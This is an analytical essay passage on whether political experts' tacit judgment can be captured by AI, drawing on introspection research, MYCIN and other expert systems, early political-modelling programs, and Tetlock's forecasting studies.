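Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds the person had tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when pressed about how they found the solution. One participant, a psychology professor, credited mental images of monkeys swinging from trees. When Maier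 gave some people a useless hint before the real one, all of them said the useless hint had helped.

These are small choices by people with no special skill in making them. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking test doesn't discredit introspection, because the causes of a decision are different from the process of deciding. Even if that is right, it doesn't help developers much, because they want to learn the causes from the whip. The whip's stated reasons for postponing applied just as well to votes that went ahead and passed, so they may not help developers find those causes.

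### Testing premises 2 and 3

Premise 2 of the argument against transfer, that tacit knowledge cannot be fully stated, holds up reasonably well as a claim about what a particular expert can say when asked. But it is much too strong as a claim about what anyone could ever say, since physicists eventually explained the wire.

Premise 3, that a machine acquires only what someone has stated, is less plausible. Language is the clearest counterexample. English speakers say "a big old red bus" and wince at "a red old big bus", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. A language model also gets the order right, after training on text written mostly by people who couldn't state the rule. That text includes some grammar books, but no grammar comes close to covering everything fluent writers do.

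*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that large language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, meaning rules that a system represents only implicitly but that causally affect its behaviour. This definition is less demanding than Polanyi's. It leaves open whether the model understands anything, but transfer doesn't require understanding.

The argument needs a meaning of "state" that makes premises 2 and 3 both true, and I don't see one. Premise 3 is false if stating means putting a rule or a reason into words. A defender might reply that the training text "states" the grammar because every sentence displays it. Stating would then mean leaving any usable record, which makes premise 3 roughly true. But an expert's recorded decisions would also state the expert's judgment in that sense, and nobody has shown that tacit knowledge can't be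 stated this way, as premise 2 requires.

The sugar factory shows how an unstated skill can appear in a record. An operator might be excellent at hitting 9,000 tons without knowing how. The log would show the operator employing 700 workers after an output of 5,000 tons, 800 after 7,000 and 1,000 after 11,000. A program could find the pattern from a few such lines: add nine to the last output in thousands of tons, halve the result, and employ that many hundred workers. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) goes further, at least in its title, by having the machine explain the skill too. But if the clerk had left the previous output out of the log, the operator's choices would look almost random, and no program could recover the rule from them. The whip's file has this defect wherever the whip reacted to something the clerk didn't see.

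A model that learns from people's behaviour also learns their biases. If it were trained on the stocking choices, it would learn to prefer the pair on the right, which is a real pattern that the shoppers couldn't state but that nobody would want a model to copy.

### Bodies and communities

A better objection gives up premise 3 and holds that some knowledge isn't available from records at all. Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked rule-based AI in 1972, argued that people notice what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and a stake in what happens, and that computers have none of these. A whip can feel a meeting turning hostile before forming any thought about it, and knows what it is like to be afraid of losing a seat.

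Collins's own career suggests that someone can learn much about a practice without taking part in it. He spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and came to understand their physics largely by talking with them. He and Thorne think that he still lacked the apprenticeship in physics as a whole that would have helped him make the physicists' judgments. For an adviser, having a body matters mostly as a way to get information about other people. A recording could supply some of that information, or the whip could tell the model that B looked ill.

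Collins (2024) puts more weight on belonging to a community. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, he argues that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up in a society. Language models have had no upbringing to give them moral understanding, so people have to socialize them afterwards by correcting them. He allows that later models might acquire an equivalent if they could understand speech and recognize objects well enough.

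Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn which papers to take seriously mainly by talking in small, closed groups, which language models are not part of. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard way of detecting the waves. A physics professor had written it, and one respondent called it professionally done, but they all decided to ignore it because they had never heard of the journal or the author and the style was subtly wrong. Collins and Thorne are even more doubtful about language models' judgment on subjects entangled with policy, such as Covid lockdowns, where experts had to assess, among other things, whether people would obey.

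They also tried a new version of the Monty Hall problem on twenty language models in April 2025. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat. Switching to B raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. All twenty models advised switching. All ten people who answered the same question raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer the goat, in which case it is better to stay with A.

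It is a good puzzle, and it resembles the common political mistake of applying the usual answer after the stakes have changed. But it is weak evidence. Collins and Thorne used a single question, the models they tested are now old, and they discarded four of their fourteen human replies, two of them for giving an answer without an explanation. They also predicted that models would handle the puzzle within a year or two, once people had written about it, so later success wouldn't count against their theory. An earlier episode does seem to count against it. ChatGPT failed a version with glass doors in 2023 and later learned to solve it, which they attribute to online discussion or developers' corrections. Collins then invented a version in which the goats defecate on their way in. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and he and Thorne write that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

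Their general conclusion is that models fail on new kinds of question that nobody has written about, except in fields with very settled methods. Mathematics, where AI models now prove new theorems, may be such a field, but politics plainly isn't.

The best reply is that communities write down much of what they do. Parliaments publish their debates, ministers publish diaries, and journalists publish what rebels told them. These records contain many examples of what counts as a threat, a snub or a promise, though reading them is not the same as being present. McIntyre reads Ryle and Oakeshott as holding that tacit knowledge resides in individuals, who learn it from one another. If they are right, being a member of a community matters because it gives a learner enough examples, and there may be other ways to get them.

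Collins and Thorne treat emails and text messages as a continuation of conversation between people who already know each other. A whips' office that did much of its business by text message would therefore be recording the talk they consider essential, though the whips might never hand over the messages.

Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a model inside an expert group to learn from what its members say. They think it would be dangerous for models to take in speech continually, because expert groups control who gets a hearing and developers could not check everything the models heard. In a whips' office, the model would hear bluffs, gossip and members lying about how they meant to vote. It would have to learn whom to believe, and a newcomer who asked the whip for a rule would probably not get one.

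## Why interviewing experts for rule-based systems stalled

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers asked experts for rules and often got them. They used these to build expert systems, which are programs that reason with if-then rules. In a blinded test, one of these programs chose antibiotics at least as well as specialists did.

The approach then stalled, although some systems remained in use. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) followed up by telephone on a set of commercial systems from a 1987 catalogue. Companies had stopped using most of them by 1992, but about a third were still thriving. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, but companies seldom publish their failures. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* surveyed British organizations and found that they used expert systems very little, often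 in routine roles.

The programmers who interviewed experts had several problems, some of which had nothing to do with the experts. A common explanation for why the work stalled is that the experts couldn't say what they knew. If that were the only problem, it would be good evidence for premise 2 of the argument against transfer, that nobody can fully state tacit knowledge.

### Interview, rule, test case, correction

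*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by the developers of the Stanford medical program MYCIN, describes how they worked. A knowledge engineer, who understood the program but not the subject, first spent a long time with the expert, agreeing on what the important concepts were and how they were related. Then they went round a loop:

1. The expert tells the engineer which rule to add or change.
2. The engineer changes the program.
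3. The engineer runs old cases to see whether the change has broken anything.
4. If it has, the engineer goes back to the expert.
5. If it hasn't, the expert tries new cases until the program makes a mistake, which leads to another rule.

They stopped when the program had handled a substantial number of new cases without trouble.

An engineer who interviewed the invented whip might begin with the rule that a member who has backed the party on pensions before and hasn't complained about this bill will probably vote for it. This rule gets the old cases right. But when the whip tries it on Thursday's vote, the program counts Member B as safe, and the whip objects that B always complains, so B's silence is a warning sign. The engineer adds a condition about members who have gone quiet. That condition might then fail on a member who has gone quiet because of a family illness.

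MYCIN advised doctors on treating serious infections. van Melle (1978), in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives one of its rules, number 36, which in plain English is roughly this:

> If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is a bacteroides.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When the facts are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its least certain condition. If the laboratory is sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 certain about the oxygen, the rule supports bacteroides with a strength of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Certainty factors are loosely based on probability theory, but they are not probabilities.

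*Knowledge Engineering* shows a rule from the 1974 version of the program that adds two conditions, that the organism came from the blood and that it probably entered the body through the gut. These conditions raise the certainty to 0.9. Experts found these numbers hard to choose. Some wanted to see similar rules first, so they could at least decide whether the new evidence was stronger or weaker than the old.

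MYCIN eventually had about 500 rules and worked backwards through them. To identify an organism, it looked up every rule that could bear on the organism's identity, checked what information each rule required, and asked the doctor only for what it couldn't work out. If the doctor replied "WHY" to a question, the program showed the rule it was trying to apply. The whip can't give such a definite answer when asked why the vote should wait.

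### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten patients with meningitis. A doctor unfamiliar with how MYCIN worked chose difficult and varied cases from a county hospital's records, and the researchers summarized each one. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student all prescribed treatment from the same summaries. The researchers added the treatment the patients had actually received to this set of prescriptions.

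Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Rated acceptable (of 80) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
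| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, which is too small a lead to call it better than that specialist, but it clearly performed at a similar level. It also prescribed fewer drugs than the patients' own doctors, who in six cases had used two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

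Yu and colleagues admit that ten cases is a small number. The judges also disagreed a good deal. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, and the other four rejected that treatment. MYCIN also started from a written summary, after someone else had examined the patient, noticed the rash, and decided what to write down. A whip's clerk summarizing the pensions vote for such a program would have to know to include B's silence.

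Still, much of the knowledge in MYCIN came from specialists' experience, and the program applied it to new cases as well as other specialists did. This meets the report's definition of transfer. It happened in the 1970s, through interviews, published cases and hospital records, in a field where practitioners speak freely of clinical intuition. The testing method could also be useful in politics. Yu and colleagues designed it for decisions with no clear right answer, and former whips could judge unsigned memos about a vote in the same way.

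### The bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, popularized the idea that knowledge acquisition was the field's bottleneck. He had worked on DENDRAL, an earlier program that identified chemical structures. Its first version had the atomic weight of carbon written into its code, so a programmer who wanted to add an element had to rewrite part of the program. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power came mainly from its specialist knowledge and less from its method of reasoning. Progress therefore depended on getting knowledge out of experts and into a usable form, which was very slow.

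Doyle (1984), in *Expert Systems Without Computers*, quotes a 1977 passage in which Feigenbaum says of the expert, "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." Although this sounds like Polanyi, Feigenbaum thought this private knowledge could be uncovered, and he was complaining about how much work that took. He says a second person can uncover it by painstaking analysis, working through a large number of very specific problems, and that experts can sometimes do it themselves.

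### Why the systems stalled

There is good evidence that experts had trouble saying what they knew. The MYCIN developers write in *Knowledge Engineering* that the hardest part was the beginning, when the expert had to organize the subject to solve problems. They suspected that the vocabulary that experts use with novices wasn't good enough for expert work. Slatter likewise says in *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design* that much of an expert's knowledge is hard to capture as rules, even in a narrow field.

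Slatter also cites an experiment in which Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared an expert's rules for diagnosing soybean diseases with rules that a program derived from a few hundred diagnosed plants. The program's rules ranked the correct disease first in about 97% of new cases, compared with about 72% for the expert's rules. Psychologists have found something similar with statistical models of human judges. The soybean result suggests that the expert's rules were a poor summary of what there was to know, though it doesn't show that the expert diagnosed plants badly.

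Some experts, however, did manage to write down what they knew. Doyle reports that two "mystery" experts at a 1980 workshop had documented their expertise thoroughly before any engineer arrived. Each of the competing teams built a working prototype in a couple of days. Doyle thought these experts were unusually motivated but not unusually good at explaining themselves. According to van Melle, some of MYCIN's experts said that writing rules had made their thinking more consistent.

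Sometimes the rule format was the problem. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the program's rules left out the structure, strategy and supporting reasons behind them. One rule told the program not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Doctors know that the drug stains growing teeth, so they might still give it to save a child's life. They could have explained this in a sentence, but the rule had no place for it, so the program applied the age limit without the reason.

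This omission contributed to a second problem, the programs' failure outside a narrow field. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) calls MYCIN "shallow" because it linked symptoms to diseases and treatments without any model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a drug cures it. MYCIN therefore couldn't reason from physiology about an unusual case, as a doctor can. Doyle complains that a system might handle one case perfectly and fail on a slightly different one, often surprising everyone except the engineer who built it.

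*Major Lessons from This Work*, by MYCIN's developers, describes which problems suit their method. The possible answers should come from a list drawn up beforehand, which in MYCIN's case contained 120 organisms. The vocabulary should be limited, and the program should have to explain a single snapshot of the facts, not track a changing situation. Experts should also need some time to reach an answer. Thursday's vote meets almost none of these conditions. The whip answers in seconds, the members' intentions change by the hour, and nobody can list in advance everything that might make a politician rebel.

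Large sets of rules were also expensive to maintain. The best-documented case is R1, later called XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to check orders for its computers and work out how the parts fitted together. According to Bobrow and colleagues, the program grew from about 750 rules in the first prototype in 1980 to about 3,500. The company put more than 50 person-years into it and nearly cancelled it three times because it kept making mistakes. It eventually configured over 97% of orders for one family of machines. Maintenance remained costly, but the savings easily justified it.

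About half of the rules added to R1 covered new types of computer or new tasks, such as the layout of cables. Even a perfect set of rules in 1980 would have needed most of these additions, because the job had changed. The rules were also less independent than their designers had hoped. MYCIN's developers had assumed that an expert could add a rule without looking at the others, but experts sometimes had to understand how the whole program would use a rule before they could write it properly. Anyone maintaining a party whip's rules would have the same trouble after every general election, when the rules would have to be updated for a changed group of several hundred members.

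Finally, people often didn't use systems that worked. Stanford's team intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its knowledge base on infections in 1978. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on, and type in laboratory results already stored on another computer. A consultation could have taken half an hour or more. Edward Shortliffe, who built much of MYCIN, later told Scientific American that unrealistic expectations had been a major problem for medical AI.

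Gill's survey is the best evidence on how much each of these problems mattered, because it covers many systems, including lesser-known ones. Gill found that most of the abandoned systems had not failed technically or economically. They were abandoned because users hadn't accepted them, the developers had left, nobody had managed the change from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities had changed. This is strong evidence against blaming the stall entirely on experts' inability to explain what they knew.

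But the survey started from a catalogue of systems that had been built, so it would have missed any project abandoned early because the expert could only say "it depends". The difficulty of putting knowledge into words probably determined which fields had expert systems at all, and the other problems then ended most of the systems that existed. An expert system for politics would have failed at the earlier stage, before there was a working program to neglect, because the problems of inarticulate experts and narrow rules are worst in politics.

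### Asking about real incidents

Interviewers can do much better than asking experts for their rules. Psychologists developed a family of methods called cognitive task analysis, which uses structured questions to find out what skilled people notice, expect and decide as they work. Gary Klein and colleagues, who had studied how fire commanders make decisions, developed one version called the critical decision method.

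The interviewer asks for a real incident in which the expert's skill made a difference. The expert tells the story once without interruption. They then go back over it together to build a timeline and mark the points where the expert might have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard, what they expected to happen next, what would have changed their mind, and what a beginner would have missed.

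Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used this method in the early 1990s with experienced nurses who cared for premature babies. Infections can kill these babies quickly, and the nurses sometimes recognized an infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses tended to credit intuition or experience when the researchers asked how they did this, but when asked about particular babies, they described specific signs, such as a slight change of colour, limpness, unresponsiveness, or no longer tolerating feeds. Some of the signs were missing from the medical literature, and some were the opposite of what a doctor would look for in an adult.

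The researchers compiled the signs and used them and the nurses' stories in training material for less experienced staff. Most of this seemingly tacit knowledge turned out to be relational, in Collins's sense, because the nurses could state it once somebody asked the right question.

The nurses' stories in the study can't show how often the signs mislead, because a nurse is more likely to remember an infection she detected than a false alarm. The phrase "a slight change of colour" is also useful only to someone who has seen many babies, so a trainee who learns the list knows where to look but may still not see what a veteran sees. A language model given the list would depend on a nurse to report the colour.

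In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Richard Clark and colleagues measured how much surgeons leave out when nobody questions them like this. They asked trauma surgeons to describe how to put a temporary shunt into a damaged femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps, where the surgeon has to choose what to do rather than carry out an action.

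The 70% figure comes from about ten surgeons and one procedure. The complete list of steps came from a cognitive task analysis of a single surgeon, and another surgeon approved it. The comparison therefore favours the structured interview, since anything that only the unaided surgeons mentioned might not count as a step. The figure also can't simply carry over to whips, because an operation has an agreed order, while no one could draw up a complete list of steps for deciding whether to hold a vote.

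The method would carry over more easily. An interviewer could ask the whip about a vote last year that everyone else thought was safe, including what made the whip count again, which member the whip rang first, and what a new whip would have made of that conversation. The answers might add several pages to the handbook. But some of them would probably be wrong, because the whip could invent a plausible reason and sincerely believe it, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. Nurses can check a suspicion against a blood test, but a whip who postpones a vote has no comparable way to check whether it would have been lost.

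MYCIN's developers had reached a similar idea through engineering, and they built a second program, TEIRESIAS, to help experts correct MYCIN directly. When MYCIN got a case wrong, the expert proposed a new rule, and TEIRESIAS checked that the rule would at least apply to that case. The infectious disease specialists never used TEIRESIAS routinely, but the developers concluded that fixing a mistake in a specific case was an effective way to focus an expert's attention. The whip's margin note about Member B works for the same reason. Today a language model can also propose written guidance from an expert's records or comments for the expert to correct.

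### Programs that modelled politicians

Researchers also wrote rule-based programs about politics. They began before MYCIN, and mostly wanted to understand how politicians think, not to advise them.

Robert Abelson, a psychologist at Yale, began working in the late 1950s on what became known as the "ideology machine". In a 1965 paper, he and Douglas Carroll said only that it represented a well-known right-winger. By 1973 Abelson had identified him as Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate. Goldwater had set out his views at length in print, so Abelson could model him without his cooperation.

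The program described in *Abelson's Ideology Machine* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008) stored beliefs as pairs of an actor and an action, such as "Cuba" and "subverts Latin America". Every actor and action had a rating, from very good to very bad. A user typed in a claim and its source, such as Adlai Stevenson, a leading Democrat, saying that Cuba threatens Latin America.

If neither the claim nor its opposite was already in memory, the program searched for support. It accepted a claim about a group, such as liberals, if it could link at least half of the group's members to actions of that kind. If the only liberals in its memory had been Stevenson and Earl Warren, one example involving Stevenson would have been enough for it to accept the claim about liberals, including Warren.

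The program's response depended on the ratings. If a trusted source reported that a good actor had done something good, the program expressed joy and stored the claim. If the actor was bad, it tried to explain the good deed away. The explanation could be that another actor controlled the bad one and deserved the credit, that the deed was an accidental by-product of something else, or that it would lead to a more fitting result later. The program became more likely to reuse explanations that had worked, so it could develop a settled style, which Abelson and Carroll described as paranoid, apologetic or Pollyanna-ish.

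Abelson and a colleague tested one small part of the program's reasoning on people. The program let one matching action represent a whole class of actions, but it needed at least half of the actors in a group to represent the group. People were also more willing to generalize about actions than about actors, although the difference wasn't large. This result is evidence about how people in general reason, and it doesn't test whether the program could predict what Goldwater would say or whether he would have been right.

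Jaime Carbonell's POLITICS (1978), also from Yale, took in short accounts of world events and answered questions about them from a conservative or liberal American point of view. Carbonell encoded each ideology mainly as a ranking of goals. The conservative ranking put containing communism above avoiding conflict, and the liberal ranking reversed that order. He was modeling political types rather than people he had interviewed. His demonstrations on sample events showed that changing the ranking could produce a different and recognizable reading of the same news, but they could not show which reading was better.

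*Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery, 1994), a review first presented in 1988, describes several programs that tried to reproduce actual decisions. For one of them, Stuart Thorson and Donald Sylvan wrote 63 rules to represent President Kennedy's beliefs about cause and effect in international affairs during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The program took in Soviet actions and new advice, then searched for an option that would lead to an acceptable outcome. It reproduced the early stages of the crisis. The researchers then changed the history, for instance by making the Soviets more or less averse to risk, to see what Kennedy would have done, but nobody can check those answers. The program also settled for the first acceptable option it found, so its choice depended on the order in which it considered the options.

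ROSTOW, a program by David Sylvan and Stephen Majeski, modelled one adviser, Walt Rostow, during the Kennedy administration's decision in late 1961 to send more military advisers to Vietnam. Sylvan and Majeski used the paper trail to follow the decision through about a dozen stages and tried to reproduce what Rostow recommended at each. Some rules described how Rostow himself interpreted situations, and others were general norms of bureaucratic behaviour. Kennedy's known views limited what the program could propose. Mallery reports the criticism that the supposedly general norms became mixed with specifics of the case, but he thinks the approach is important because it treated a decision as something that happens between people who write to each other.

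*POLI* (Taber, 1992) covered a longer period. The program, whose name is short for Policy Arguer, encoded beliefs behind American policy in Asia in the 1950s. Taber's references include President Truman's memoirs, annual surveys of international affairs and studies of public opinion. He tested the program against what the United States actually did in response to events in the region and reports that it was very successful. It also generated the arguments and counterarguments that officials used to justify the alternatives, which is harder than matching the decisions alone. But someone writing rules about the 1950s decades later knows how the decade went, unlike an adviser in 1950, and can choose the rules to fit.

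The Japanese Energy Supply Security Expert (JESSE), which Donald Sylvan, Ashok Goel and B. Chandrasekaran described in 1990, first classified the threat to Japan's energy supply and then selected a suitable plan from a stored set. This is a plausible account of how a ministry deals with a familiar kind of crisis, but the system would be less help in a crisis for which nobody had stored a plan.

### Judgment or belief?

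These programs mostly modeled what officials believed. Their builders judged a program by whether it would say or do what Goldwater, Kennedy or the State Department would have said or done. A program could pass this test perfectly and still give terrible advice, because an accurate model of a mistaken official repeats the official's mistakes. The test was reasonable for researchers who wanted to explain foreign policy, but POLI's success in reproducing American decisions in Asia is little evidence that those decisions were wise.

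ROSTOW came closest to capturing political judgment. It had rules about which recommendations a president will consider and how to frame them, which an adviser has to know. A whip uses similar knowledge to tell a minister that part of a bill will have to go. But ROSTOW was still tested on whether it matched Rostow, whose advice on Vietnam many people think was disastrous.

Mallery also reviewed a system that Douglas Lenat and colleagues designed to help intelligence analysts predict military attacks from reports of troop movements. It kept two pictures of the situation, one based only on strong evidence and one that also included weak evidence, on the assumption that the truth lay between them. The prototype had 60 rules. Researchers could have checked its warnings against later events, but this would have measured only forecasting, which is one part of political judgment.

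None of these programs had a trial like MYCIN's, in which independent experts compared the program's advice on new cases with practitioners' advice, without knowing which was which. Mallery concluded in 1988 that none was ready for real decisions, and he advised against relying on AI in critical areas of national defence. He also objected that the RAND Corporation's large simulation of American and Soviet decisions did not adequately account for how history shapes a leader's view of a situation. Its designers treated learning as a change of assumptions, which leaves out analogies with earlier crises.

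The political programs are also a poor test of interviewing, because the researchers worked largely from documents or general knowledge. Kennedy was dead, the officials of the 1950s had left office, and Abelson and Carbonell were modelling public ideologies. The documents contain what officials were willing to write down for their colleagues or for posterity. Some researchers interviewed leaders to map which ideas the leaders associated with good and bad outcomes. Mallery notes that this restricted them to accessible leaders, and that the maps stayed fixed even though the leaders could change their minds.

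## Whether political experts have skill worth copying

A second argument against transfer doesn't depend on whether experts can explain themselves. It concerns whether their judgment is good enough to copy:

1. Copying an expert's judgment is worthwhile only if the expert judges well.
2. People learn to judge well only where observable signs reliably indicate what will happen, and where they soon find out whether they were right.
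3. Much of politics offers neither.

Therefore much of what a machine copied from a political expert would be confidence without skill.

### When intuition deserves trust

Premise 2 comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). Klein admired the intuition of the fire commanders he had studied. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments, including those of professionals, go wrong in predictable ways. The two expected to disagree about when to trust experts, but after several years of work found that they mostly agreed.

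Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings the answer to mind from memory. This produces skill only in a valid environment, where observable cues have a stable relationship to later events or to the results of possible actions. The expert doesn't have to know what the cues are. The nurses who spotted infections in premature babies could not at first say what they had noticed. A burning building very likely gives some sign before it collapses, but a trader probably can't use public information to predict how a particular share will do, because the price would already reflect it.

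The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Even if a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage shows warning signs, an experienced firefighter may not have had the opportunity to learn them.

A valid environment can still be very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn which bets improve their chances. A whip who gives a bill an 80% chance of passing should expect to lose one such vote in five, so a single defeat is weak evidence of the whip's skill or lack of it.

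Kahneman and Klein hold, however, that people make long-term political forecasts in an environment with close to zero validity, as they do when predicting individual share prices. They argue that the twentieth century would surely have gone very differently if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue but didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients he suspected and his predictions came true. A party whip could make a similar mistake by shutting a loyal member out of meetings on suspicion of disloyalty, then taking the member's eventual rebellion as proof that the suspicion was right.

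Experts can't reliably detect such mistakes by how confident they feel. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments barely predicted performance, yet he felt just as confident about the next candidate. A model trained to imitate those assessments would have learned to sound confident too.

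Skill also varies by task within a profession. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors belonged on both lists because they did well at some of their tasks and badly at others. Kahneman and Klein think this mix is normal for experts. If so, we have to specify the task before we can judge whether a whip is worth copying.

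### Tetlock's experts

The best-known evidence on political experts comes from Philip Tetlock, who followed 284 of them for almost twenty years. They included political scientists, economists, journalists and intelligence analysts. Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed. Accounts differ on whether the study collected 28,000 or 82,361 predictions, probably because some count questions and others count outcomes.

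Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert's predictions were only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than any group of experts. Qualifications, ideology and access to classified information didn't explain which experts did well.

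The experts were also too sure of themselves. A review of *Superforecasting*, a later book on Tetlock's research, reports that events they gave little or no chance happened about 15% of the time, and their "sure things" failed to happen about 27% of the time. A model that learned from these experts when to call an event certain would be wrong about roughly a quarter of the events it called certain.

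The better experts differed from the rest in how they thought. Tetlock took his names for the two styles of thinking from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs applied one big idea to many subjects and were quick to call things certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources and methods, and often said "however" and "maybe". Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better and sometimes beat the rule that predicted more of the same. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* cites figures from Tetlock's book showing that the best foxes' forecasts explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%. Developers who picked their expert for sounding decisive would probably pick a hedgehog.

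The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005) that Tetlock's study was harsh on experts because it left out questions they would have found too easy. Experts might have done far better than chance on questions where their field had reached a consensus. This is a good reason not to conclude that political experts know nothing, but it matters less to a prime minister, who doesn't need a whip's advice about votes that everyone expects to win.

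### The forecasting tournaments

Tetlock's first study covered forecasts of events up to five years ahead. In 2011 the research arm of the American intelligence agencies began a tournament for forecasts over much shorter periods. Five university-based teams competed to make the most accurate forecasts, and Tetlock helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of the project's forecasters over two years. The forecasters made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within a given three-month period. They could revise their forecasts as news came in.

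The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened for each possible answer. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. The forecasters averaged 0.30, while spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53 on these questions.

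Some forecasters were reliably better than others. Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on the first 25 questions, then followed both groups through the rest of the tournament. The groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for two years. If the early differences had been luck, the two groups would soon have scored about the same.

After the first year, the project placed the top 2% of forecasters in elite teams and called them superforecasters. About 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and the best of them scored 0.14 in the second year. Working with each other may have helped them stay ahead, but it can't explain the gap between the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters, because Mellers and colleagues left the elite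 teams out of that analysis.

Part of the skill could be taught. The project randomly assigned some people to a short course in probabilistic reasoning, which taught them to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and beware of wishful thinking. They became more accurate, and so did people assigned to work in teams. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the project's victory to training, teamwork, the selection of top forecasters and better ways of combining forecasts.

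The tournaments show that some people can forecast politics well a few months ahead, but they don't show that politicians can. The project recruited forecasters through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and their average age was 36. The best forecasters earned their reputation from their scores. Because a minister's reputation may come from rank or a good memoir instead, developers would do better to copy people who have a record of scored forecasts.

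Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain why these forecasters did so much better than Tetlock's earlier experts. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and the organizers recalculated scores whenever a question closed. But Mellers and colleagues point out that most feedback came after a long delay, and that political events kept changing while people were forecasting them. Premise 2 is therefore a little too strict, since skill appeared in conditions far from ideal.

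### Which political tasks can teach skill

Premise 3, that much of politics offers neither valid cues nor good feedback, is true of only some political tasks. The table shows whether six of them meet the feedback condition. It describes opportunities to learn rather than actual skill, because nobody appears to have measured how good whips or ministers are at these tasks, as Tetlock did for forecasting.

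| Task | When the result arrives | How clear the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the votes for a bill | Within days | Very clear, if the vote goes ahead |
| Telling whether a member is wavering | Days or weeks | Fairly clear, though the whip's own actions may change the member's mind |
| Choosing between this week and next | Days | Unclear, because only one of the two votes takes place |
| Negotiating a coalition or treaty | Months | Mixed: everyone sees whether there was a deal, but not whether a better one was possible |
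| Reforming pensions | Years or decades | Poor, because the economy and later governments also affect the outcome |
| Going to war | Years, or never | Very poor, and people disagree about what would count as success |

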